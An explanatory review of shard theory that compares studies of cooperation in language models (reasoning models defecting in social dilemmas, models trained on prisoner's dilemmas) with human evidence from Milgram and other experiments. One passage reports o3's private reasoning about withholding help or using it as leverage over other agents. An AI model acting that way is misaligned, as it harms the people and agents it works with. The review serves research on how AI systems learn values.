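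Without written reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers had it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33 per cent of trials. Most of the drop had occurred by five or six steps. In a separate test, asking the model to reconsider its first answer lowered its cooperation rate by 57.7 per cent.

They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning from five developers, running 100 trials of each game. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. In the Dictator Game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none. In the table, the first result is for models without reasoning and the second is for models with it.

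| Models compared | Cooperated in Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed to public good | Average share given in Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |
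| Qwen3-30B without and with extended thinking | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% | 50%, 10% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the gap varied widely. With reasoning, Claude still cooperated in more than 90 per cent of trials in the first two games, while Qwen stopped altogether. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without reasoning. There was no such consistent difference in how often models paid to punish people who had cheated or taken from others. OpenAI's o1 punished a player who took from a third party in 59 per cent of trials, compared with GPT-4o's 98 per cent, but reasoning models from DeepSeek and Anthropic did so slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

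Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more in the early rounds by relying on GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50 per cent.

The design limits what these results show about reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 may differ in ways other than reasoning, so the Claude and Qwen comparisons, which turn reasoning on and off, are more informative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the cooperative choice was always "Option A", and the researchers didn't reverse the order to check whether models favoured the first option.

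In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado suggested that human feedback had trained the models to cooperate by default, while the models' reasoning methods came from work on competitive problems such as poker. Shard theorists could say that the two kinds of training had built different shards. No direct evidence from inside the models supports either explanation.

### What later experiments add

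Reasoning models also did badly on the whole in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. The agents could join an institution that let members pay to reward or punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B, a model without built-in reasoning, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4. The researchers classed contributions of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. These made up 69 per cent of o1-mini's contributions and none of those from the four models without built-in reasoning.

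But average contributions from o3-mini, another reasoning model, rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At the high setting its contributions were split, with 66 per cent at 15 tokens or more and 30 per cent at 5 or fewer.

Reasoning models also differ in how often they think about withholding help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), a study of tasks where agents lose nothing by helping, researchers read the private thoughts that agents wrote before acting. They found explicit reasoning about withholding help or using it as leverage in 39.3 per cent of the thoughts from OpenAI's o3, and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

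Newer models may defect whether or not they reason. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four social dilemmas and found that the newer ones almost always defected when they played once, even with reasoning turned off. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. However, the researchers told every model to maximize its own points, so the defections partly reflect obedience. Li and Shirado gave no such instruction.

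Instructions alone can't explain the differences between studies, because the setting also matters. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview failed to cooperate in a public goods game with punishment, but coordinated perfectly once they could send each other messages. GPT-4o's 96 per cent cooperation rate in Li and Shirado's game was therefore not a fixed trait that reasoning then reduced.

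What a model reasons about also affects how much it cooperates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds while varying how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, the agents cooperated less when they could see more of the past, and removing written reasoning often made the drop smaller. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one game. After training, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across all four games when it could see 80 past rounds.

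Training a model to think about long-run consequences can increase its cooperation, including in games it hasn't trained on. It is less clear whether the style of reasoning caused the increase. Liu and colleagues chose the training examples for their reasoning and not for the action taken, but 98 per cent of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate directly.

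### A second look at one choice

Soares worries about a lasting change in values, which none of these experiments on reasoning measured. In Li and Shirado's reconsideration test, the model received its first answer with the instruction "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again," and then chose again in the same game. Its weights stayed the same, so it would start a new conversation with the same tendency to cooperate. Nobody asked it to compare how it treated different partners or to adopt a rule for the future.

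To study how a model revises its values, researchers could show it a record of its conduct toward many partners and ask it to choose a rule to follow. They would then test it on partners who weren't in the record. A model with fixed weights could keep the rule only in text it carried forward, such as notes to itself. Further training could make the change more permanent. For example, a model rewarded after reasoning its way to defecting may become more likely to reason that way again.

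The existing results are still relevant to Soares's argument because they suggest which tendencies influence a model while it deliberates. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o wrote five steps that began with clarifying the objective and ended with uncertainty and "maximizing self-interest". This resembles the AI Soares describes, which is nice to particular people but harsh when it thinks about game theory. If a model revised its values while reasoning like this, its cooperative default might have little influence on the result. A model trained to think about long-run consequences might reach a different conclusion.

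### Whether reasoning in words fits the shard picture

When a language model reasons in words, each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model creates some of the context that activates its own shards. A sentence comparing payoffs might activate habits learned from solving math problems, while a sentence about what a partner needs might activate a habit of helping. On this account, GPT-4o can become less generous without changing its values if something it writes activates a different shard.

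Liu and colleagues found some support for this kind of dependence on context. When they replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation and kept the prompt the same length, cooperation recovered substantially. But a model whose only goal was its own long-run points might respond the same way, because a cooperative history also suggests that the other player will keep cooperating.

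The *CoopEval* results fit less easily with the idea of many separate habits. Tewolde and colleagues found that models recovered about 80 per cent of the gains available from full cooperation when they could agree on contracts that paid them for particular actions, and about 70 per cent when they could hand their decisions to a mediator. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, which looks more like one planner applying a single aim to new rules.

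Shard theory can describe such a planner as an agentic shard that follows instructions or seeks high scores. But if the theory can explain both a model that cooperates from habit and one that calculates every move, the results give it little support. The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since a model may make a choice and then rationalize it.

A more direct test would add a sentence about the partner's needs to a model's reasoning, without changing the payoffs or what the partner was likely to do. If that sentence activated a cooperation shard, the model should cooperate more often. A model that only maximized its own points would have no reason to change its choice.

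## Evidence from human cooperation

Pope and Turner built shard theory largely from observations of people, and they say it explains some oddities of human kindness. Most people would wade into a pond to save a drowning child but give much less to save children far away. People offer about the same sum to help a few thousand victims as to help a hundred times as many. In Milgram's experiments, whether ordinary people kept giving a stranger what they believed were painful shocks depended heavily on the setting.

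### The drowning child and the oil ponds

According to shard theory, people feel more compelled to save a drowning child in front of them than to help a distant one because they have usually been praised or thanked for helping someone they could see or hear. A child struggling in the water closely resembles those occasions and activates the shards that formed then, whereas a charity's letter about a distant child does so only weakly. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* describes a similar but broader pattern, in which people feel more responsible for those who are close to them in various ways and put family, friends and compatriots first.

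Evolution could produce this pattern without any reward during a person's life. Our ancestors could help only people nearby, so an inborn response to visible distress would have served them well enough. The difference may also be partly practical, because a bystander at a pond can see that the child needs her, while a donor has to trust the charity.

These explanations make different predictions about people with unusual histories. An emergency operator spends years earning thanks from callers she never sees. If shard theory is right, a distant child's plight should feel more urgent to her than to a lifeguard with the same inborn responses. (A real comparison would have to allow for the possibility that the two chose their jobs because they already differed.)

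In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues ran the best-known study of insensitivity to numbers. They asked people what they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The offer per bird fell from 4 cents to about 0.04 cents.

Shard theorists can say that picturing an oil-soaked bird activates a concern for animals, and that the picture hardly changes with the number of birds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues gave a similar explanation without mentioning reward: people judge the whole problem by imagining a typical case. Or people may be paying for the feeling of having done their part, and would pay the same for it however many birds there are. All three explanations predict that people will offer about the same amount for any number of birds, so the result doesn't favour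 any of them.

### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962, Milgram asked volunteers to act as "teachers" and give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard condition, the learner cried out from the next room while an experimenter told the teacher to continue, and 25 of 40 teachers went up to 450 volts.

Milgram ran 23 conditions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the count for each against his handwritten records. The table lists the 21 conditions in which obeying meant continuing to 450 volts.

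| Condition | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant read the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two other teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Learner did not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner mentioned heart trouble | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| All the teachers were women | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| A second experimenter took the learner's place | 13 of 20 (65%) |
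| Standard condition | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter left and put another teacher in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Heart trouble, with different actors | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Heart trouble, in a dingy office away from Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Learner agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
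| Participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter left, with a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Another teacher suggested shock levels without authority | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The lowest of three teachers' bids set the shock | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
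| Two other teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chose the shock levels alone | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In the other two conditions, obeying the experimenter meant stopping, and all 40 participants stopped. In one of them, the learner himself urged the participant to go on.

Shard theorists can explain much of this with two shards, one for obeying authority and one against hurting people. Bringing the learner closer activates the shard against hurting people, and obedience falls from 65 to 30 per cent. When the experimenter leaves, there is less to activate the obedience shard. Haslam and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of 14 features of the experiments, and found that features on the experimenter's side and on the learner's side mattered about equally.

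The strongest factor was whether anyone gave an explicit order to increase the shocks. When a fellow participant took charge and gave the orders, 55 per cent obeyed him. If people have an obedience shard, direct orders seem to activate it more reliably than the status of the person giving them.

Other results fit shard theory less well. The learner's heart trouble made no difference to obedience once Haslam and colleagues controlled for the other factors, although a shard that responds to someone's danger should respond more strongly to greater danger. Moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office also had no reliable effect, even though a university looks much more like the schools where most people learned to obey. A shard theorist could reply that the learner's screams had already activated the first shard fully, and that the experimenter mattered more than the building. But someone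 who knew only the theory could as easily have predicted that both changes would affect obedience.

Pope and Turner knew Milgram's results before they wrote the theory, and rival theories explain many of them too. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* describes three. The first is that people avoid openly defying authority because others would think badly of them. This fits the table well, since two rebellious teachers would make defiance look acceptable, and participants can't openly defy an experimenter who isn't there. The second is that participants obeyed because their role surprised them, and the third is that people tend to continue what they have started. Neither surprise nor this tendency can by itself explain why obedience fell so far when the experimenter left the room, since participants were just as surprised and faced the same series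 of switches.

In Milgram's standard condition, 25 people obeyed and 15 refused to go on, although the setting was the same for all of them. Shard theory's distinctive claim is that such differences come largely from what rewards had taught each person. Milgram's conditions varied only the setting, so they can't test this claim.

The data also have weaknesses. Many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script. Laboratories may encourage unusual obedience. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers in its author's experiments disobeyed orders, 21 of them for prosocial reasons.

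### Honesty in different situations

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in class, at home and in games. They reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that how a child behaved in one situation was a poor guide to how that child behaved in another. The average correlation between two tests was only about 0.2. They concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations, which is close to what shard theorists mean by context-bound values.

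Later psychologists objected that a single test is a noisy measure. If each pair of tests correlates at r, the average of k tests should correlate with the average of k similar tests at kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.2, this gives 0.71 for ten tests and 0.83 for twenty. So children who seemed inconsistent from one test to the next could still differ quite reliably in overall honesty.

The 0.2 matters more to someone about to make one deal with a stranger, while the higher figures matter more to someone who will make a hundred varied deals with him. But a high average doesn't show that a child has one general value of honesty. A child whose parents and teachers had rewarded honesty separately in fifty settings would also score well, and might still cheat in a new one.

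### Cooperation learned in a laboratory

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand came closer to testing shard theory's mechanism because they controlled the rewards. Their participants first played a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas with different partners for small sums of money. In every round, partners earned 4 units each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected.

In the cooperative environment, someone who defected against a cooperator earned 5 units, and after each round the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing. If a player's partner was equally likely to always defect or to start by cooperating and then copy the player's last move, the player would earn 19.5 units per game on average by using the copying strategy and 10 by always defecting. In the uncooperative environment, someone who defected against a cooperator earned 6 units, and the game had only a 1 in 8 chance of continuing.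 Defecting gained 2 units immediately and risked less than half a unit of expected later earnings, so cooperating couldn't earn more than defecting.

After about 50 rounds, 96 people played four one-off games with anonymous partners. Those from the cooperative environment were substantially more generous, even in the Dictator Game, where the recipient can't respond. Peysakhovich and Rand found the same effect online with recipients who had taken no part in the earlier games, so the givers weren't simply repaying people who had been kind to them. Wealth doesn't explain the difference either, because the researchers gave the cooperative group a smaller starting sum so that it wouldn't end up richer.

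In a second experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative environment were also more likely to pay to punish someone who had been selfish to a third person. Across both experiments, they reported more trust in people generally.

This would be expected if rewards for cooperating had strengthened something broader than a habit of choosing one option in one game. But the new games took place in the same laboratory soon after the old ones. Everyone had also been through one environment or the other, so the uncooperative environment may have made people meaner without the cooperative one making them kinder. And the researchers assigned whole sessions to an environment, six in the first experiment and ten in the second, so chance could have affected the results more than if they had assigned participants individually.

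Other studies have also found that cooperation can carry over. *Spillover modes in multiplex games* cites several experiments in which people played a repeated game that favoured cooperation and then a one-off game, and all found a positive effect.

It may not last long, however. Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018), in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had 168 people play 25 rounds of long games and 25 rounds of short ones, in one order or the other. When people moved from long games to short ones, cooperation fell only from 48 to 40 per cent at first, but then declined quickly. When they moved from short to long, it jumped from 18 to 55 per cent in a single round. Cooperation would not have risen so fast if it were a habit that only repeated reward could change, so the players had evidently understood the new rules.

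At the end, participants gave about 19 units out of 100 in a Dictator Game, whichever set they had played last. This doesn't contradict Peysakhovich and Rand, because everyone had by then experienced both environments. Arechar and colleagues also had participants play a Dictator Game at the start. The 70 per cent who gave something in that game went on to cooperate more than the others in the short games, where cooperating didn't pay, but not in the long games. Some people apparently arrived with a tendency to cooperate, which the strong incentives in the long games concealed.

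### Whether intuition favours cooperation

The environments in *Habits of Virtue* had much less effect on people who scored well on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers. Peysakhovich and Rand explain this with the social heuristics hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, cooperation becomes an intuitive default because it usually benefits people in daily life, but people who think carefully realize that selfishness earns more in a one-off game with a stranger. This resembles a cooperation shard that a planner can override. The reasoning models that Li and Shirado tested showed a similar pattern.

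The best-known evidence came from Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), who found that people contributed more to a shared pool when they had to decide quickly. Later studies had mixed results. In 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues combined 21 replications whose methods were fixed in advance. When they counted everyone assigned to each condition, people told to hurry contributed 0.4 percentage points less than people told to wait.

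In the replications, among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed about 10 points more. But two-thirds of the people told to hurry missed the deadline, and those who met it were probably different to begin with. The replications therefore give no good reason to think that hurrying makes people cooperate.

Arechar and colleagues found that cooperative choices took 1.40 seconds on average and defections 1.69 seconds. This is weak evidence for a cooperative intuition, because people both decided faster and cooperated more in the long games, so game length may explain the difference.

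Researchers can also test whether the default to cooperate weakens when cooperation is no longer rewarded. *Behind the Paper* describes a study in which people came to a laboratory twice and decided whether to share money with anonymous strangers, with nothing to gain in cash or reputation. The study found, as its title states, that "Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation". Giving also fell in Arechar's experiment, by about 6 units between the first Dictator Game and the last. Under shard theory, people should become less generous when giving brings them less than they expected. But participants may have kept the same values and only learned that nobody in a laboratory would thank them.

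### Inborn drives and inherited differences

One objection is that reward during a lifetime explains only part of human kindness. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees with shard theorists that much of the brain learns from scratch. But he thinks people's concern for each other depends on particular inborn social drives, which nobody has yet specified well enough to build into a machine. An AI system without these drives might understand people perfectly but care about them no more than a sociopath does.

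Turner has said that shard theory owes an enormous amount to Byrnes's picture of the brain, and that he knew of no disagreement between them about neuroscience. They differ more over the implications for AI, since Turner expects the theory to apply to artificial learners too.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that people are less like blank slates than shard theory implies. He cited evidence that empathy, helpfulness and attitudes to dishonesty are partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the variation between people. Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary. If a measure of generosity correlated at 0.5 in identical pairs and 0.3 in fraternal pairs, heritability would be roughly 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.4. The remaining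 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation would reflect growing up in the same home.

Miller cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs. The average heritability was 0.49, and the home the twins shared typically had a negligible effect.

Turner replied that a trait can be heritable even if no gene specifies it directly. Mathematical ability is heritable, but he doubts that the genome encodes mathematics. Genes may instead affect how quickly some part of the brain learns or how its neurons are first connected. They may also affect the reward circuitry, so that one child finds smiles and praise more rewarding than another child does and learns more from them.

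Heritability also measures only differences between people. If every child received praise for sharing, the remaining differences in generosity might be mostly genetic, even if no child would have learned to share without the praise.

The negligible effect of the shared home seems harder to explain. If parents build cooperation shards by praising children who share, siblings raised together should be more alike in cooperativeness than their genes alone would make them. A shard theorist could reply that parents treat siblings differently, or that friends and teachers provide most of the important rewards. But shard theorists would then need to specify which rewards matter, and the theory would be somewhat less appealing as a guide to raising cooperative children or training cooperative machines.

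Miller also challenged the argument that genes can't hard-code an attitude to an abstract concept like death because they can't locate that concept in an adult brain. He argued that genes build hands and eyes without a finished example to work from, so they could build values too. Turner answered that evolution can favour people who avoid dying, or who care more about their own group. He doubts only that genes can specify a circuit that fires exactly when someone thinks about death. He added that the theory's account of learning doesn't depend on the brain starting out mostly unformed, though he would trust that account less if the brain turned out not to start that way.

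### Values that people learn from being told

A person can also come to think that distant strangers matter without ever being rewarded for helping one. She may have read that they do, or seen someone she admires send money abroad. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024), a review by a recent cognitive science graduate, argues that most of the ideas behind our long-term plans come from imitation and culture.

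The review accepts that conditioning depends on context. In one experiment it describes, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The rewarded colours later caught their attention at once. But people also direct their attention according to their goals, and they can consciously connect experiences that have little in common on the surface. Someone who notices that she helps only the people she can see may use a principle she has heard to extend her help to others. These influences would make human values depend less on the situations in which they were learned than simple conditioning suggests.

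A commenter on *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* with 23 years of experience in computational neuroscience thought shard theory was right about networks trained by reward but wrong about people, who also choose explicit goals. Another reader defended the theory, arguing that brain structure affects values mainly by changing what a creature finds rewarding and what it can learn.

Turner's 2022 account of the theory already covered moral reflection, which he described as deliberation among shards. So he can accept that thinking spreads a value to new situations. He would still have to explain why a principle influences someone who has only heard it. One possibility is that praise for listening to parents and teachers has built a shard that favours whatever they recommend. The review itself makes only modest claims about the influence of principles. It describes conscious thought as occasionally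 interfering with behaviour, and points out that people wouldn't struggle with diets if conscious thought usually prevailed.

### What people can show about an artificial learner

Turner uses the human case mainly as proof that learning from reward can work. People are the only general intelligences we know of that have acquired human values. If shard theory is right about how they did it, anyone who argues that training by human feedback must fail has to explain why something similar succeeds in people. Turner allows that there may be an explanation, because people and AI systems could learn differently from similar rewards.

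Inborn drives are an obvious candidate. Every participant in *Habits of Virtue* arrived with human drives and about two decades of social life, and about an hour of small payments then changed how generous they were. This is good evidence that incentives can adjust an existing cooperative tendency, but it doesn't show whether the same payments would create concern for others in a learner that started with none.

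When Miller pressed him about the fear of death, Turner described three possibilities that apply equally well to kindness. Genes may be able to write such a value directly into a brain, in which case developers might learn to do something similar. Genes may be unable to do this, and simple rewards plus experience may be enough. Or genes may be able to do it only by means that developers lack, in which case the human example offers developers little help. Turner thought the second possibility was the most likely for the fear of death. The evidence from people doesn't settle which is true of kindness, but the small effect of the shared home is a reason to be cautious about explaining it by simple rewards and experience.

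Early training on human writing teaches language models much of what people learn from being told, including the principle that distant strangers matter, but it doesn't give them a bodily reaction to a scream. People nearly always have both the principle and the reaction, so studies of people can't easily show how much the principle would affect behavior on its own.

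## Language models trained to cooperate in games

Researchers can choose one game, decide exactly which acts of cooperation earn a language model reward there, and then test the model in other games. They have less control in experiments on people, where they set only a tiny part of the rewards in a person's life. Most of the work with language models has used the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma

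In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the points Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used to train their models in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, with the agent's points first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

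The agent gets one more point by defecting, whether its partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The partner has the same incentive. But if both defect, each gets 1 point, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated.

In a repeated game, an agent may cooperate purely for its own benefit, as in Peysakhovich and Rand's cooperative environment. Over ten rounds against that experiment's copying strategy, usually called tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 30 points and always defecting earns 13. Cooperation is stronger evidence of a general value when defecting would earn more points and the partner can neither discover the defection nor retaliate.

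### One training game and four test games

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, to play the repeated game, mainly against tit-for-tat. They labeled the moves "action1" and "action2" in the prompt and never named the game, so that the model couldn't rely on descriptions of it in its earlier training data.

The researchers trained several versions of the model with a policy-gradient method. A selfish version received its own points as reward. A welfare-trained version received both players' combined points. A norm-trained version lost 3 units of reward whenever it defected against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise received zero reward.

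The selfish version learned to defect almost every time, probably because each reward covered only one round. Cooperating with tit-for-tat would have earned it more in the long run. The welfare-trained version settled into mutual cooperation. The norm-trained version almost never broke its norm and cooperated more often than the norm required.

The researchers then tested five separately trained copies of each version in four other games, with new names for the moves and a partner who moved at random. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is best for a player whose partner also cooperates. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make matching moves but disagree about which. In Defective Coordination, both do best by making the move labelled "defect".

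The norm-trained version carried its rule into all four games. It mostly defected after its partner had defected, but almost never after its partner had cooperated. The welfare-trained version cooperated nearly all the time in every game. Whether that was right depends on the game, as the average total for both players shows if the partner makes each move half the time:

| Game | Total if the agent cooperates | Total if it defects |
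|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

Always cooperating produces the highest total payoff, or ties for it, in every game except Defective Coordination, so only that game can distinguish a model that has learned to seek a high total from one that has learned to make the cooperative move. The welfare-trained model kept cooperating in that game. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it learned a bias toward cooperation because mutual cooperation was always the best outcome in training. The agent that ran right instead of looking for the coin made the same kind of mistake.

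### Labels and positions

Every test game used the same kind of payoff table as the training game, so the model could have carried over a habit tied to the table. Some of the researchers' checks suggest that it did.

Replacing the old names with "action3" and "action4" made little difference. But when the researchers kept the old names and swapped their meanings, the model still chose by name. The selfish version kept choosing "action2", which had meant defecting and now meant cooperating, so it looked very moral, while the morally trained versions looked worse.

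The researchers also rearranged the table. Only reversing both the rows and the columns changed the results much. The selfish version then appeared more cooperative than the morally trained ones, because it still chose the same position, which now held the cooperative move.

In another check, Tennant and colleagues removed the payoffs and told the model only that it was playing a game and had to choose "action3" or "action4". Most versions named one of the moves more than 80 per cent of the time, and the norm-trained version usually chose "action3". Without payoffs, neither move is cooperative. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned to pick whichever name comes first in numerical order.

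The model did well when the prompt gave the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. It did less well with a story about whether to clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to clean alone. Its choices there were closer to random, but they still tended to match its training. That tendency is ambiguous because cleaning together was again the lower-numbered move.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model generalized. The checks support this criticism. A preference for certain names and positions could explain much of the transfer, although the checks don't rule out that the model learned something about cooperation.

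Researchers can also look inside a model for a mechanism that several games share. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that increases cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when researchers amplify it. In Stag Hunt, however, amplifying it makes the model more likely to hunt hare, the safe choice that doesn't depend on the partner. In Bach or Stravinsky, it has an effect only at extreme strengths. The direction influences more than one game, but if it represented cooperativeness in general, it should have made the model more likely to hunt stag.

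### Games and tasks that look less alike

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested transfer to games with different rules. They used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They trained two copies of GPT-4o by imitation, without reward, each on 400 worked solutions to the game, no two with the same payoffs. The self-interested copy learned from solutions that maximized the player's own payoff. The moral copy learned from solutions that gave half the weight to the player's own payoff and half to what the player would get if everyone followed the same strategy.

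The researchers then tested both copies in two more games. In the Trust Game, one player can invest money, which grows, and the other decides whether to return some of it or keep it all. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get almost nothing if the other player refuses.

| Choice | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after its partner has cooperated | 0% | 89% |
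| Returns money in the Trust Game | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split in the Ultimatum Game | 100% | 100% |

The second player always earns more by keeping the money in the Trust Game, just as they do by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The self-interested copy never cooperated as second player in the prisoner's dilemma, the game it had trained on, but it returned the money in the Trust Game more than half the time. The difference between the copies fell from 89 points in the prisoner's dilemma to 33 in the Trust Game, and there was no difference in their Ultimatum Game proposals. GPT-4o also tends to cooperate before any of this training, so the moral copy's 88 per cent doesn't show how much the training added.

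The moral copy responded to payoffs. In one version of the sequential game, mutual cooperation paid each player 45, while exploiting a cooperator paid 90 and left the victim with 10. The copy cooperated with a cooperative first player only 32 per cent of the time in this version, but always did so when mutual cooperation paid 55. This change fits the rule it had learned, but not a fixed preference for one move. Players were equally likely to take either role, so if everyone exploited a cooperative first player, each would average 50, which is better than 45 but worse than 55.

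Lu and colleagues also had the copies set prices as one of two competing sellers. When the prompt encouraged collusion, ordinary GPT-4o set the highest prices and the moral copy the lowest. When the prompt encouraged competition, the moral copy charged less than self-interested competitors would settle on. The moral copy was the least cooperative toward the other seller and the best for customers, so whether it counts as "more cooperative" depends on whether that means cooperating with the other seller or with customers.

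Results on moral stories are mixed too. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained three larger models with moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma. In 30 short scenarios, two models' choices became slightly more ethical after training, and the third's became slightly less ethical.

### Training a model to reciprocate

A model that always cooperates is easy to exploit. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, compared three kinds of training. When they rewarded each model for its own payoff, models from several families became greedy in all three games. When they rewarded the combined payoff, the models cooperated, but greedy partners could exploit them.

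Their third method, Advantage Alignment, changes the advantage in the policy-gradient update. If we leave out the discounting of earlier rounds, the new advantage is:

own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × sum of own earlier advantages

The positive constant β sets the strength of the added term. A move that benefits the agent's partner gets more reinforcement if recent rounds have gone better than expected for the agent, and less if they have gone worse. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and to stop cooperating with a partner who treats it badly.

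In one of the games, players exchange messages about how much they value some coins and then propose how to divide them. The table gives the average points per round.

| Agent and partner | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-payoff agent with another like it | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined-payoff agent with a greedy partner | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal agent with another like it | 41.6 | 41.6 |
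| Reciprocal agent with a greedy partner | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal agent with a combined-payoff partner | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocal agents lost little to greedy partners, but they got more than half the points with unconditional cooperators. An agent that followed the goodwill rule would behave this way, since a partner who never retaliates gives it no reason to be fair. But two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which may account for some of the difference.

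Piche and colleagues tested each agent with new kinds of partner, but only in the game it had trained on, so their results don't show whether an agent that learned to reciprocate over coins would reciprocate in another task.

### A graded test

When Lu and colleagues moved from the prisoner's dilemma to the Trust Game, the wording, choices and payoffs all changed at once, so we can't tell which change narrowed the difference between the copies. For a clearer test, researchers would start from the training game, change one feature at a time, and then combine the changes. They would give the same tests to the original model and to a copy trained for its own payoff.

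| What changes | Example | What a failure would suggest | Tests after cooperation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Reverse the payoff table, or tell a story with the same payoffs | The model learned a name or a position | Tennant and colleagues, with mixed results |
| Payoffs | Keep the layout, but make the other move better for both players | The model learned a move and not its purpose | Tennant and colleagues, with a clear failure; Lu and colleagues, with some success |
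| Task | Replace the game with a negotiation or a shared job | The tendency is tied to games | Lu and colleagues and Singh, with mixed results |
| Observation | Make it impossible for the partner to discover a defection | The model was protecting its reputation or seeking approval | Not tested separately in these studies |
| Stakes | Multiply every payoff by 100 | The model cooperates only when little depends on it | Not tested separately in these studies |

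At every step, researchers should include a version of the game in which cooperating helps nobody, for instance because the partner's points go to no one. A model that still makes the "cooperative" move in that version is probably following a habit.

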